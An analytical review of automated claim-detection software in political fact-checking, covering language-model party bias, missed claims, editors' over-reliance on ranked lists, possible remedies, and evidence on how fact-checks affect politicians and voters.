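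Tests of judgments other than check-worthiness give reason for concern. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) used language models to repeat an experiment in which human coders had rated political statements more favourably when they were labelled as coming from Austria's Greens and less favourably when labelled as coming from the far-right FPÖ. Each model rated 200 statements with each of four party labels and with no label, and the party label changed how models rated the same statement. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judgments of texts whose source was disclosed, withheld or false, and found that the source affected how far models agreed with identical statements.

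Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, ran a similar test on an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model played 791 invented citizens who read 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Each post appeared with no name and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 to +1, naming Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered agreement by 0.10, and naming Santiago Abascal, of the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. The study measured agreement rather than check-worthiness, and a model biased against a speaker might give that speaker's claims higher scores for checking.

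Effects may also be small or specific to certain models. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, changed only the poster's profile on claims that PolitiFact had rated. Telling a model that the poster had a lower-status job changed its truth judgments by less than one percentage point, and the effect appeared only in two models trained with the same published recipe. None of seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more, but all seven took the poster's record into account. Six of them rated how likely a claim was to be false on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings were 1.3 to 7.0 points higher when the profile listed two earlier posts rated false. If a check-worthiness model saw such a record and reacted in the same way, people whose claims fact-checkers had already rated false would move up the list, reinforcing the feedback described above.

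### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to hide the speaker. The prompt that Amatya and colleagues used contains the statement but not who made it, so a name can affect the model's output only if it appears in the statement. Hiding names does not equalise the results. ClaimBuster had no feature for the speaker or the party, but its scores still differed by party and candidate. Positions can also reveal the speaker. Yeste and colleagues removed leaders' and parties' names from posts, but a keyword rule still flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one of the three leaders. For instance, only Sánchez could speak for the government. Editors also need to know who is speaking to judge how much a claim matters, so a newsroom could hide the name during scoring and show it to the editor afterwards.

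Quotas would reserve places on the list for each party or topic. In Neumann and Wolczynski's simulation, checking the top claims from each topic, rather than the top claims overall, cut the majority's advantage from 1.94 to 1.32 and raised the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022. The average benefit across the network fell from 0.030 to 0.025. Quotas for parties are harder to defend if one party misleads more. In the earlier example with 300 and 200 false claims, giving each party 40 checks would catch about 9% of party A's false claims and 11% of party B's. In Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's model, the best strategy for voters is unbalanced. It gives the politician who is more likely to lack a true fact just enough scrutiny to prevent false statements. A newsroom would need to know which politician that is, and it would have trouble persuading the politician's supporters.

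Greene and colleagues suggest adding checks of a random sample of representatives, chosen to cover different states and levels of seniority. This would reach politicians whom neither reporters nor software would otherwise select, and it would supply training labels that the ranked list had not influenced. If reporters also picked claims at random, the sample would help measure how often each party misleads. But if 30% of one party's claims and 20% of the other's were false, fact-checkers would need to check about 290 claims from each party, or nearly 600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, PolitiFact made roughly 820 checks of members of Congress in four years. Many of the sampled claims would also interest few readers.

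Greene and colleagues also want fact-checkers to document which statements they considered and how they decided whether each was checkable. A newsroom that uses software could add each claim's score, the cut-off and the model version. Outsiders could then see whether a claim was left out because of a low score or because an editor passed over it, and they could recalculate the party balance under their own assumptions. This would help because bias is hard to measure, as Card, Lin and Smith (2018) point out in *Politifact Language Audit*. However, published scores would also show speechwriters which wording ranks low. Publishing them some weeks after each speech would make it harder to adjust wording during a campaign, but speechwriters could still learn from old scores.

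## Whether fact-checkers rely too much on the machine's list

An editor can correct a flaw in the list only after noticing it. A *wasted check*, in which an editor takes on a trivial claim because the software ranked it high, is much easier to notice than a *missed claim*, an important claim that no editor sees because the software ranked it low.

A wasted check takes a reporter about a day, and colleagues usually find out because the reporter complains that there is no story or readers ignore the article. They find out about a missed claim only if a rival checks it or a listener writes in.

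Day-to-day use reveals a tool's precision but not its recall. If editors think 30 of the 50 claims on a list are worth checking, precision is 60%, no matter how many other check-worthy claims the software missed.

Omissions are also harder to spot than mistakes. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this on language models rather than people. Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answer keys with either two wrong entries added or two right ones deleted. The model caught 71% of the wrong entries and restored 10% of the deleted ones. One explanation is that a reviewer can question only the candidates it can name. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) repeats this explanation in a study of AI-written clinical notes. An editor can question each of the 50 claims on a list, but to say what is missing, the editor would have to know what else politicians said that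 day.

### Some newsrooms depend on the list and others ignore it

Newsrooms tend to judge claim detection by the time it saves. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists it as a clear success for newsroom efficiency. The most detailed recent figures come from members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network, who tried Full Fact's software in Arabic. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), more than 25 organisations used it and 15 answered surveys before and after. Before using it, one of the 15 typically spent less than an hour a day on media monitoring. Afterwards, eight could extract claims in under an hour. Twelve could check speeches live, including seven that could not do so before, and the software became the main way of finding claims for five.

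Full Fact supplies the software and is looking for money to restore the service, so it has an interest in good results. At least ten users did not answer, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The before and after figures are not exactly comparable either, since monitoring the media involves more than extracting claims.

The published results don't cover missed claims. Thirteen organisations said they could follow more outlets than before, which probably reduced the number of claims they missed overall. But the five that came to use the software as their main source of claims had less chance of noticing what it missed. They also depended on its supplier. When Google's funding ended in 2025, the network lost access, and its members went back to monitoring by hand.

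Fact-checkers who work on social media commonly depend on tools. Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, asked 16 professionals what share of the claims they checked came from monitoring or fact-checking tools. Two said almost all, eight said 60% to 90%, and six said 40% to 60%. The researchers had sought out organisations with technology partners, so these shares are probably higher than average. Many of the tools were search and monitoring programs that do not score check-worthiness.

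American political fact-checkers made little use of the machine's list in 2018. *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) describes daily emails from the Duke Reporters' Lab, each with 50 statements that ClaimBuster had scored highly. From January to August, the emails led to 11 published checks by national fact-checkers, more than half of them in the first several weeks. If the emails went out every weekday, that is about one check for every 800 statements. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, expected three quarters of each email to be of no interest and tended not to open them when busy. The lists also included remarks by CNN's own journalists, which the software could not reliably remove.

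Ignoring the list can also lead to missed claims. In 2018 the emails included a claim by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company, but the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel checked it only after Duke's staff contacted the paper personally, according to Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020).

These cases suggest that fact-checkers rely on a list when it replaces their own monitoring and neglect it when it arrives as an extra email. The cases do not show how often either habit makes a newsroom miss an important claim.

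### What fact-checkers know about how the list works

A fact-checker who understood how the software selects claims could guess what it tends to miss. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. Six used AI tools to look for claims, and most had given little thought to how the tools worked. One journalist in Nigeria had a theory, based on the sentences Full Fact's live-debate tool picked out, that it looked for figures and words such as "highest", "lowest" and "the best". The theory is plausible, since ClaimBuster also favours numbers, and the journalist could use it as a reason to listen harder for accusations without figures.

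Warren and colleagues call claim detection a relatively low-stakes task, partly because fact-checkers can compare several tools, so an error by one matters little. This argument is more reassuring about wasted checks than about missed claims, because several tools that favour claims with numbers could all miss the same vague accusation. Four of the ten fact-checkers in the study also came from places where cost limited the tools they could use.

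The interviewees wanted explanations that matched their own work, such as which posts a program had searched and which keywords it had used. One had tried a claim-detection tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which the interviewee thought no journalist would understand. Seven of the ten wanted to know about a system's origins, especially its training data.

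For claim detection, Warren and colleagues suggest showing the search keywords and the features that raised a claim's score. An editor might then see that "doubled" had raised the score of the hospital waiting-list claim. But explanations of listed claims give editors no information about the claims left out. One fact-checker in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* distrusted Facebook's list because "algorithms hide a lot of stuff", and wanted fact-checkers or independent organisations to compile it instead.

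### Experiments in related tasks

No published experiment appears to have measured over-reliance on a check-worthiness list, so the best controlled evidence comes from other tasks. The closest study of subjective judgment is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people accepted so many that the overall mix of labels shifted towards the model's. Grading the model against these labels raised its F1 for some categories by as much as 0.56 compared with labels from people who had worked alone. A newsroom that grades its software by how often editors accept its suggestions would likewise be testing it against judgments it had influenced.

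Explanations can make people rely too much on a model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge claims and found that they relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong. Giving them arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they still did not do significantly better than people with a search engine. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

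Reading mammograms is a better parallel for missed claims, because cancers are rare and a program marks suspicious areas for a person to examine. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed fewer cancers when the program marked the right place, but missed many when it marked the wrong place or nothing. When the marks appeared automatically, people missed 26% of cancers and had a false alarm rate of 30%. When they could choose whether to consult the program, they missed 32% but had a false alarm rate of 17%.

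Experience only partly protects people from relying too much on a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

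*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging. People who reviewed court documents with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from good advice outweighed the losses. However, the assistant was better than unaided people on every legal requirement, and those requirements had right answers. Editors have less to go on when deciding whether to overrule claim-detection software, because there is often no right answer about whether a claim is worth checking.

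The mammogram results may understate the risk of missed claims, because a radiologist still looks at the whole image when the program marks nothing. An editor who reads only the list never sees the sentences the program rejected, though fact-checkers can also find claims through tips, rivals and their own monitoring. The experiments are good evidence that a confident ranking would sway editors, including experienced ones, but they don't measure how many claims a newsroom misses.

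### Letting editors set the criteria

One safeguard is to let fact-checkers change the ranking. Liu and colleagues built a prototype that searched about 500 tweets on COVID-19. Four classifiers estimated the probability *p* that a tweet was verifiable, likely false, likely harmful or of public interest, and a slider gave each criterion a weight *w* from 0 to 1:

score = (w₁ × p₁)² + (w₂ × p₂)² + (w₃ × p₃)² + (w₄ × p₄)²

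Because the weights are squared, halving a weight cuts that criterion's contribution to a quarter. Participants could add further terms by describing searches and filters in their own words. For comparison, the same 16 people used a version with a single "checkworthy" slider.

The sliders showed differences in participants' priorities that a single score would hide. Some required a claim to be verifiable before considering anything else, while three from India put harm first and might respond to a dangerous opinion that nobody could check. In a survey, participants rated public interest almost as important as the other criteria, but they then gave it the lowest average weight.

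It is less clear that adjustable criteria reduce missed claims. Each participant gathered interesting claims and then chose the best three. With four adjustable criteria, an average of 2.06 of the final three came from the stage before participants wrote their own filters, compared with 1.44 for the single score. This favours the adjustable criteria, but everyone had to finish with three claims, so it does not show that the criteria helped participants find more good ones.

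In that same stage, participants made about 85 selections with each version. These covered 63 different claims with the single score and 43 with the four criteria. The sliders for the four criteria may have kept bringing the same tweets to the top, as one participant noticed. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that people with one slider spent more time refining searches and reading results. The two versions also used different sets of tweets, which could explain part of the gap. More controls may not lead a newsroom's staff to a wider range of claims.

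The researchers' decision to rank tweets lower when a classifier rejected them, instead of removing them as the first version did, probably matters more. The classifiers were 70% to 75% accurate. If they were equally accurate on claims that met the criteria, and their errors were independent, a claim that met all four criteria would have passed all four filters only 24% to 32% of the time. With ranking, an editor can still find such claims, but only by reading far enough down the list. Researchers who use software to rank papers for literature reviews have the same difficulty, and *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* reports that they have no validated rule for when to stop reading.

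### Reading a sample of what the software rejected

The most direct way to measure missed claims is to read a random sample of the rejected sentences. Researchers sometimes do this when software screens papers. For *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a language model proposed excluding 663 of 687 records. The reviewers re-read a random 66 of the 663 and agreed with every exclusion. However, the model could have wrongly excluded as many as 27 records, more than the 24 it put forward for a closer look, and the reviewers would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none of them.

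Rare claims make the sample much larger. Suppose that over several weeks the software shows a newsroom 1,000 sentences, of which 600 are check-worthy, and rejects 100,000. An editor reads 1,000 of the rejected sentences and finds four that deserved checking. The estimate of missed claims is

missed claims = 4 / 1,000 × 100,000 = 400

and the estimated recall is 600 / (600 + 400), or 60%. The table shows how precise the estimate becomes with more reading, at ten seconds per sentence.

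| Rejected sentences read | Hours | Missed claims found | Estimated total missed (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 110 to 1,020 | 37% to 85% |
| 3,800 | 11 | 15 | 220 to 650 | 48% to 73% |
| 15,000 | 42 | 60 | 305 to 515 | 54% to 66% |

Three hours of reading can therefore show that the software misses claims, but not whether it misses a few or most of them. To estimate the number of missed claims to within about 50%, the editor needs to find around 15 of them, which takes 11 hours here and would take longer if they were rarer.

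The editor can save time by reading a larger share of the sentences just below the cut-off. Suppose 300 of the 400 missed claims are among the 10,000 highest-scoring rejected sentences. Reading about 800 of those and 1,300 of the other 90,000, then scaling up the count from each group separately, estimates the total number of missed claims about as precisely as reading 3,800 rejected sentences at random. The editor should still read some low-scoring sentences, because the software's most serious errors may be among them.

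All these figures depend on what the editor considers check-worthy, and editors often disagree. An editor who knows the software rejected every sentence in the pile may also judge them more harshly. Mixing in some sentences the software had shown would hide which ones it had rejected, but the editor would have more to read.

### Showing how sure the software is

Displaying uncertainty takes almost no staff time, but editors may not know what to do with it. One of Warren's interviewees asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare percentage would increase scepticism, and wanted the program to explain the uncertainty. Both meant tools that judge whether something is true or genuine, but a check-worthiness score of 0.74 is no easier to interpret. The number also has to be accurate, and the intervals in Factiverse's calibration study were far too narrow.

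Wording also matters. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced marks on mammograms with a written message beside the image and varied how certain the message sounded. They found that these changes affected how well people detected cancers.

A warning beside a listed claim may prevent a wasted check, but it doesn't help fact-checkers find claims that the software left off the list. For that, the software would have to show some of the claims it narrowly rejected. A newsroom could reserve five of the fifty places on its list for claims just below the cut-off, but these would displace five claims with higher scores.

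### Finding claims without the software

A newsroom's own monitoring can turn up a claim that the software ranked low, but software can also find what people overlook. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), both language models found a relevant study that both human reviewers had missed.

The Reporters' Lab at Duke hired a student, Andrew Donohue, to write a separate email called "Best of the Bot", which highlighted one or two claims from ClaimBuster's list and some other sources. The first email, in September 2019, led PolitiFact to check a tweet by Joe Biden's campaign about workplace immigration raids. Choosing claims this way draws more attention to good ones on the list, but only the other sources can supply claims that the software missed.

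Independent monitoring also makes it possible to estimate recall with little extra work. Suppose that in one month staff who have not seen the list find 40 check-worthy claims, the list contains 60, and 30 are on both. The software found 30 of the staff's 40, or 75%. If it found the same share of all check-worthy claims, there were 60 / 0.75 = 80 in total, and the staff and the software both missed 10. The true total is probably higher, because people and software both tend to notice conspicuous claims.

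Independent monitoring works only if staff make their own choices before they open the list, and they may resent the extra step. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on software for literature reviews, cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that forced people to think reduced over-reliance but got lower ratings from users. Independent monitoring also uses up some of the time the software saved, and a team of three or four may not have that time to spare.

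### Recording why a claim was dropped

Editors could also record why they pass over each claim, choosing from a short menu such as "trivial", "already checked", "no evidence available" or "no time". At ten seconds each, fifty claims would take about eight minutes a day. The "no time" entries would be especially useful for training because they separate important claims that nobody could get to from claims not worth checking, which published fact-checks don't do.

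Editors can give reasons only for claims they have seen. For the rest, the software would need to save each score and the cut-off, so that the newsroom could find out whether the software had ranked a missed claim too low or somebody had skipped the email. The recorded reasons would not be fully independent of the software, since an editor who sees a high score may be slower to call a claim trivial. Hiding the score until the editor has chosen a reason would help, but the software would also have to shuffle the list, because a claim's position would hint at its score.

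## Whether these tools change political debate

Claim-detection software benefits the public only if three things happen. First, the software has to find claims that staff would have missed or found later. Then the newsroom has to publish more checks, better-chosen checks, or the same checks sooner. Finally, politicians have to become more careful, or voters have to believe fewer falsehoods. No published study appears to have followed one tool through all three steps. The evidence is much better for the last step than for the second, because most researchers have tested the effects of fact-checks regardless of how the claims were chosen.

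### From a better list to more fact-checks

Chequeado in Argentina offers the clearest sign that software can lead to published work. It launched its claim-finding bot in 2018, and a year later about one in five of its fact-checks started from a claim the bot had found, according to AllSides' *Fact-checkers use automation to maximize their impact* (2021). This doesn't show that the bot increased the number of fact-checks Chequeado published, because its reporters might otherwise have checked just as many claims from other sources, such as the radio.

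No study appears to have compared a newsroom's output or publishing speed before and after it adopted such a tool. As a rough estimate, if the tool saves one person an hour of monitoring a day and a check takes a day's work, the newsroom could publish one more check every eight working days, or about thirty a year. The tool could also help by replacing trivial checks with important ones, but nobody seems to have measured that either.

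Individual cases show that the whole sequence can work. For example, Full Fact's morning list led to the corrected report on prostate cancer screening. But such cases do not show how often fact-checkers ask for a correction and get no answer.

### What politicians do after a fact-check

The best-known experiment on politicians, *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014), tested the threat of fact-checking on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact had a local partner. Before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler sent a randomly chosen third of the legislators three letters about the damage a bad rating could do to their reputation and chances of re-election. Another third got letters that mentioned only a study of campaign accuracy, and the rest got no letters.

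Nyhan and Reifler counted the legislators whose claims PolitiFact rated half true or worse, or whose accuracy somebody questioned in the press. Of the roughly 390 who got a warning letter, 5 (1.3%) faced such criticism, compared with 22 (2.8%) of the other 780. If the letters had done nothing, about 11 of the warned legislators would have been criticized, so the result depends on about six people. The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. For PolitiFact's ratings alone, the difference was not significant even on the one-sided test.

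The experiment measured criticism of legislators, not the accuracy of their statements. Legislators who got the warning did not receive less press coverage, but Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that these legislators may have made fewer specific factual claims.

Ma (2023) tried to repeat the finding in *Fact-checking as a deterrent*, using a similar warning and examining the accuracy of legislators' tweets around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. The warning had little detectable effect, even where local media had just formed a partnership with fact-checkers. This makes the original result harder to rely on but does not refute it, because tweets during an impeachment differ from press criticism during a campaign.

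Threats of legal penalties may work better. Mello's *Supply-Side Approaches to Misinformation* reports a field experiment with almost 3,000 Brazilian mayors seeking re-election. Mayors who learned about penalties for spreading falsehoods shared less false content, but the drawback was that they also posted less overall. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of fact-checks, which carry no fines.

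The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment in Italy. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. A trained classifier, the same kind of software as ClaimBuster, picked out the checkable statements from everything the main news agencies reported these politicians saying. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checker, then identified the incorrect ones. Each week for ten weeks, the researchers randomly drew one politician who had made an incorrect statement, then one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a check of it the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter.

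The ten politicians Pagella Politica checked later made fewer incorrect statements than the others, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since a politician who has just made an error will often do better the next week. To allow for this, Mattozzi and colleagues reran the analysis 1,100 times as if Pagella Politica had checked other politicians who were eligible that week. The average drop in these reruns was less than half as large, and none was as large as the real one. Ten is a small group, but a pilot and an observational study gave similar results, bringing the total to 20 checked politicians out of 86.

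The politicians made about as many correct statements as before but fewer statements overall, and a larger share of them were unverifiable. The drop in incorrect statements may therefore be partly an illusion. If a politician reworded a false claim so that the classifier no longer recognised it as checkable, the study would count one fewer incorrect statement. ClaimBuster's scores gave politicians a reason to be vague, and the Italian results suggest that published fact-checks can do the same.

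When a politician was fact-checked, party colleagues and members of the same parliamentary committee did not change their behaviour, which limits how much a few extra checks can achieve. If a newsroom used its thirty extra checks a year on thirty different members of a 650-seat parliament, and each was more careful for eight weeks, that would add up to 240 member-weeks of greater care out of 33,800, or 0.7%. If the newsroom followed only 55 members, as in Italy, the share would be about 8%. The estimate may not apply to party leaders, who attract most checks and were not in the Italian sample.

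### What voters believe and whom they support

Voters who read a fact-check usually end up with more accurate beliefs, at least for a while. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) describe eight experiments they ran during the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign, questioning the same people more than once. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement faded over time and attitudes hardly moved.

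*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* later corrected several of the article's figures. One week after people saw a fact-check, 48.9% of its initial effect on beliefs remained, not 66%. After more than two weeks, the estimate was 34.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the errata withdraw the claim that the effect lasts that long. Only one of the six issues tracked for that long still showed a clear effect.

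The errata also raise the effect of a fact-check on attitudes, measured by how warmly people felt towards the politicians and institutions concerned, from about 0.2 points to 0.80. The article's estimate was too low because a coding error had included people who never saw the claim. Beliefs still moved about thirteen times as far as attitudes. A voter can accept that a candidate's figure was wrong and support the candidate as much as before.

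Because the effect fades, voters are more likely to remember a check published three days before an election than one published a month earlier. Claim matching may help more than claim selection because it lets a newsroom republish an old check whenever someone repeats the claim, but these experiments did not test repeated reminders.

Fact-checks also affect what people share. Before the 2019 European elections, Henry and Zhuravskaya showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party (*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*). Those who also saw a fact-check, or could choose to see one, shared the statements about 45% less.

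In ordinary use the effect is much smaller, probably because most people who see a false claim never see the check. Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, recorded the stories that fact-checkers proposed at the daily editorial meetings of the news agency AFP between December 2021 and June 2023, and compared those AFP checked with similar ones it did not. Checking reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8%.

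All of that reduction came from stories that AFP rated "False", according to *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*. If the only aim were to cut circulation, a list should put claims that are probably false near the top, but software would then have to guess at verdicts. Circulation also does not measure the value of confirming a true claim or explaining a half-true one.

### Fact-checks on the screen

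Soon after Bill Adair founded PolitiFact in 2007, readers suggested showing fact-checks while politicians were still talking, so that viewers would have less time to absorb false claims. The Duke Reporters' Lab later built a tool to do this, called Squash. Adair (2021) reports in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* that it was so fast that the team had to slow down the video, but that it made many mistakes.

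Some errors came from the transcription. When Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, spoke of a powerful storm that had swept through the state, the software produced "Armpit sweat through the last week". Other errors came from the matching. In its first test, Squash matched a remark by Trump about men walking on the moon to a Washington Post fact-check about road permits, because both contained the word "years".

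More often, Squash showed nothing. It found two matches during a Joe Biden news conference that lasted more than an hour. The team thought Squash needed dozens of existing fact-checks on a candidate, across many topics, and state and local politicians had far fewer. Poynter (2021) reports that Adair named the shortage of fact-checks and fact-checkers as one of the main obstacles to automated fact-checking.

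The display caused problems even when the match was good. Squash showed a check of a similar earlier statement, so the team labelled it "Related fact-check". It stayed on the screen for 15 seconds so people could read it, and by then the candidates might have made two more claims. Viewers could not tell which candidate's statement a "False" rating referred to.

Transcription and matching have improved since then, but these improvements do not supply missing fact-checks or make a crowded screen easier to follow. RealTiCheck could help with some of the missing fact-checks because it judges claims that nobody has fact-checked. A broadcaster using it this way would have to either show the public a machine's verdicts or make viewers wait for an editor to review them.

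In the best-documented live work during recent elections, fact-checkers rather than viewers used the software, as with Full Fact in the Sunak–Starmer debate and Stop Fals in the debates in Moldova. Full Fact has also offered its software to American newsrooms for covering elections. The accounts of this work describe what fact-checkers did and how quickly, but none measures whether viewers believed fewer falsehoods afterwards.

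### Unchecked claims that look true

Viewers may take the absence of a fact-check as a sign that a claim is true. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*, and it follows from ordinary reasoning. Suppose a newsroom labels false claims, never makes a mistake, and leaves everything else unlabelled. If a viewer thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being true, and that the newsroom catches a share *c* of false claims, then

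P(true | no label) = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

If a viewer thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the newsroom catches one false claim in six, the absence of a correction raises the probability that the claim is true only to about 0.55. A viewer who believes the newsroom catches three quarters of false claims would put it at 0.8. Software makes this overestimate worse if a newsroom advertises that it scans every sentence. Viewers may take that as a promise to check every sentence and raise their estimate of the share of false claims it catches, when the number of checks has barely changed.

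In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether tagging some false news headlines makes untagged ones seem more accurate. In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines lowered their average rating from 0.220 to 0.187 and raised the rating of the untagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229. The increase was small, but it was more than a quarter of the size of the decrease, and real newsrooms leave far more than half of all false claims unlabelled.

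In the second study, 1,568 people chose which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they chose 29.8% of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a conspicuous "FALSE" stamp, they chose 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Participants knew that Snopes had checked three quarters of all the headlines, so they had good reason to trust the unstamped ones, 80% of which were true. Few viewers of a political debate would have such information, and the effect there could be larger or smaller.

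Labelling true claims as well seems to solve the problem. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, and participants were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps were. In the formula, an unlabelled claim then keeps its original probability *p*, because a missing label means only that nobody has checked it.

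Newsrooms would have to change their habits to publish more checks that confirm a claim, since PolitiFact and FactCheck.org have published few of them. Each confirmation also takes a reporter about as long as a debunking. According to *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, researchers have studied checks of true statements much less than checks of false ones. It would take less time to publish the shortlist of claims from each debate and mark those that nobody had time to check.

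### Easy targets and accusations of bias

Ranked lists may also draw attention to statements that are easy to check. This is plausible because ClaimBuster tends to rank statements with numbers higher, but no study has compared what a newsroom checked before and after it started using a list. In the tools' defense, fact-checkers also favored easily checked statements without software. Pagella Politica, for instance, considers only statements that rest on verifiable facts or numbers.

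They can also argue that the Italian result was an improvement, since the politicians told fewer falsehoods and no fewer truths. That depends on how the vaguer statements affected listeners. If "they have abandoned our veterans" misleads people as much as a false spending figure, the debate is no better and fact-checkers have less to work with. Mattozzi and colleagues did not study voters' beliefs.

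Politicians who dislike a fact-check often call the fact-checker biased. If a machine chose which claim to check, they could also object that nobody can question its choice. When Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme, he said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created. According to Indicator, a publication whose writer had helped to start the programme, he gave no evidence for this.

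Research by Martel and Rand, described by MIT Sloan, found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment with invented social media posts and suggests that fact-checks by AI may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts. But in that experiment AI supplied the fact-check. No experiment appears to have tested whether people trust a fact-check less when told that software chose the claim.

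A neutral selection method would not end the argument. The Italian researchers chose ten politicians to check by lot, yet right-wing and populist politicians were over-represented among them. Only politicians who had made an incorrect checkable statement were eligible, and populists were more likely to have made one during those weeks. A newsroom could explain such a result by publishing its rules and the full list of eligible statements, but it would still have to defend its judgments about which statements were incorrect.

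### Fewer places for a fact-check to appear

A fact-check can change only the minds of people who see it, and American fact-checkers have lost one of their main ways of reaching people. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Under the partnership, claim matching could turn one article into labels on many posts. The 8% reduction that Cagé and colleagues measured comes from a period when AFP was a partner in Meta's programme, so a fact-check without that programme may achieve less.

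ClaimReview, the tagging system that Duke developed with Google and others, helped Google highlight fact-checks in search results and supplied the database for Squash. In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing those highlights. Publishers can still add the tags, but they have less reason to. This also affects software, because every tool that matches new claims to old fact-checks relies on someone having tagged or collected those checks.

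Google also stopped funding Full Fact in 2025, and as fact-checking projects close, fewer organisations can turn a better list of claims to check into published checks. At the end of 2026, an American newsroom that finds an important false claim can publish an article, offer it to broadcasters and ask the speaker for a correction. It can no longer count on Facebook or Google to show its findings to people who have just seen the claim.

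A fact-checker with a small audience may still influence the politicians it checks, provided they find out about the checks. Pagella Politica published its checks on its website and social media accounts and made sure that the politicians knew about them. It also advertised each check in a video, partly aimed at the streets around the Italian parliament, and politicians whose videos drew more clicks did not clearly respond more. This evidence is weak because it covers only ten politicians.
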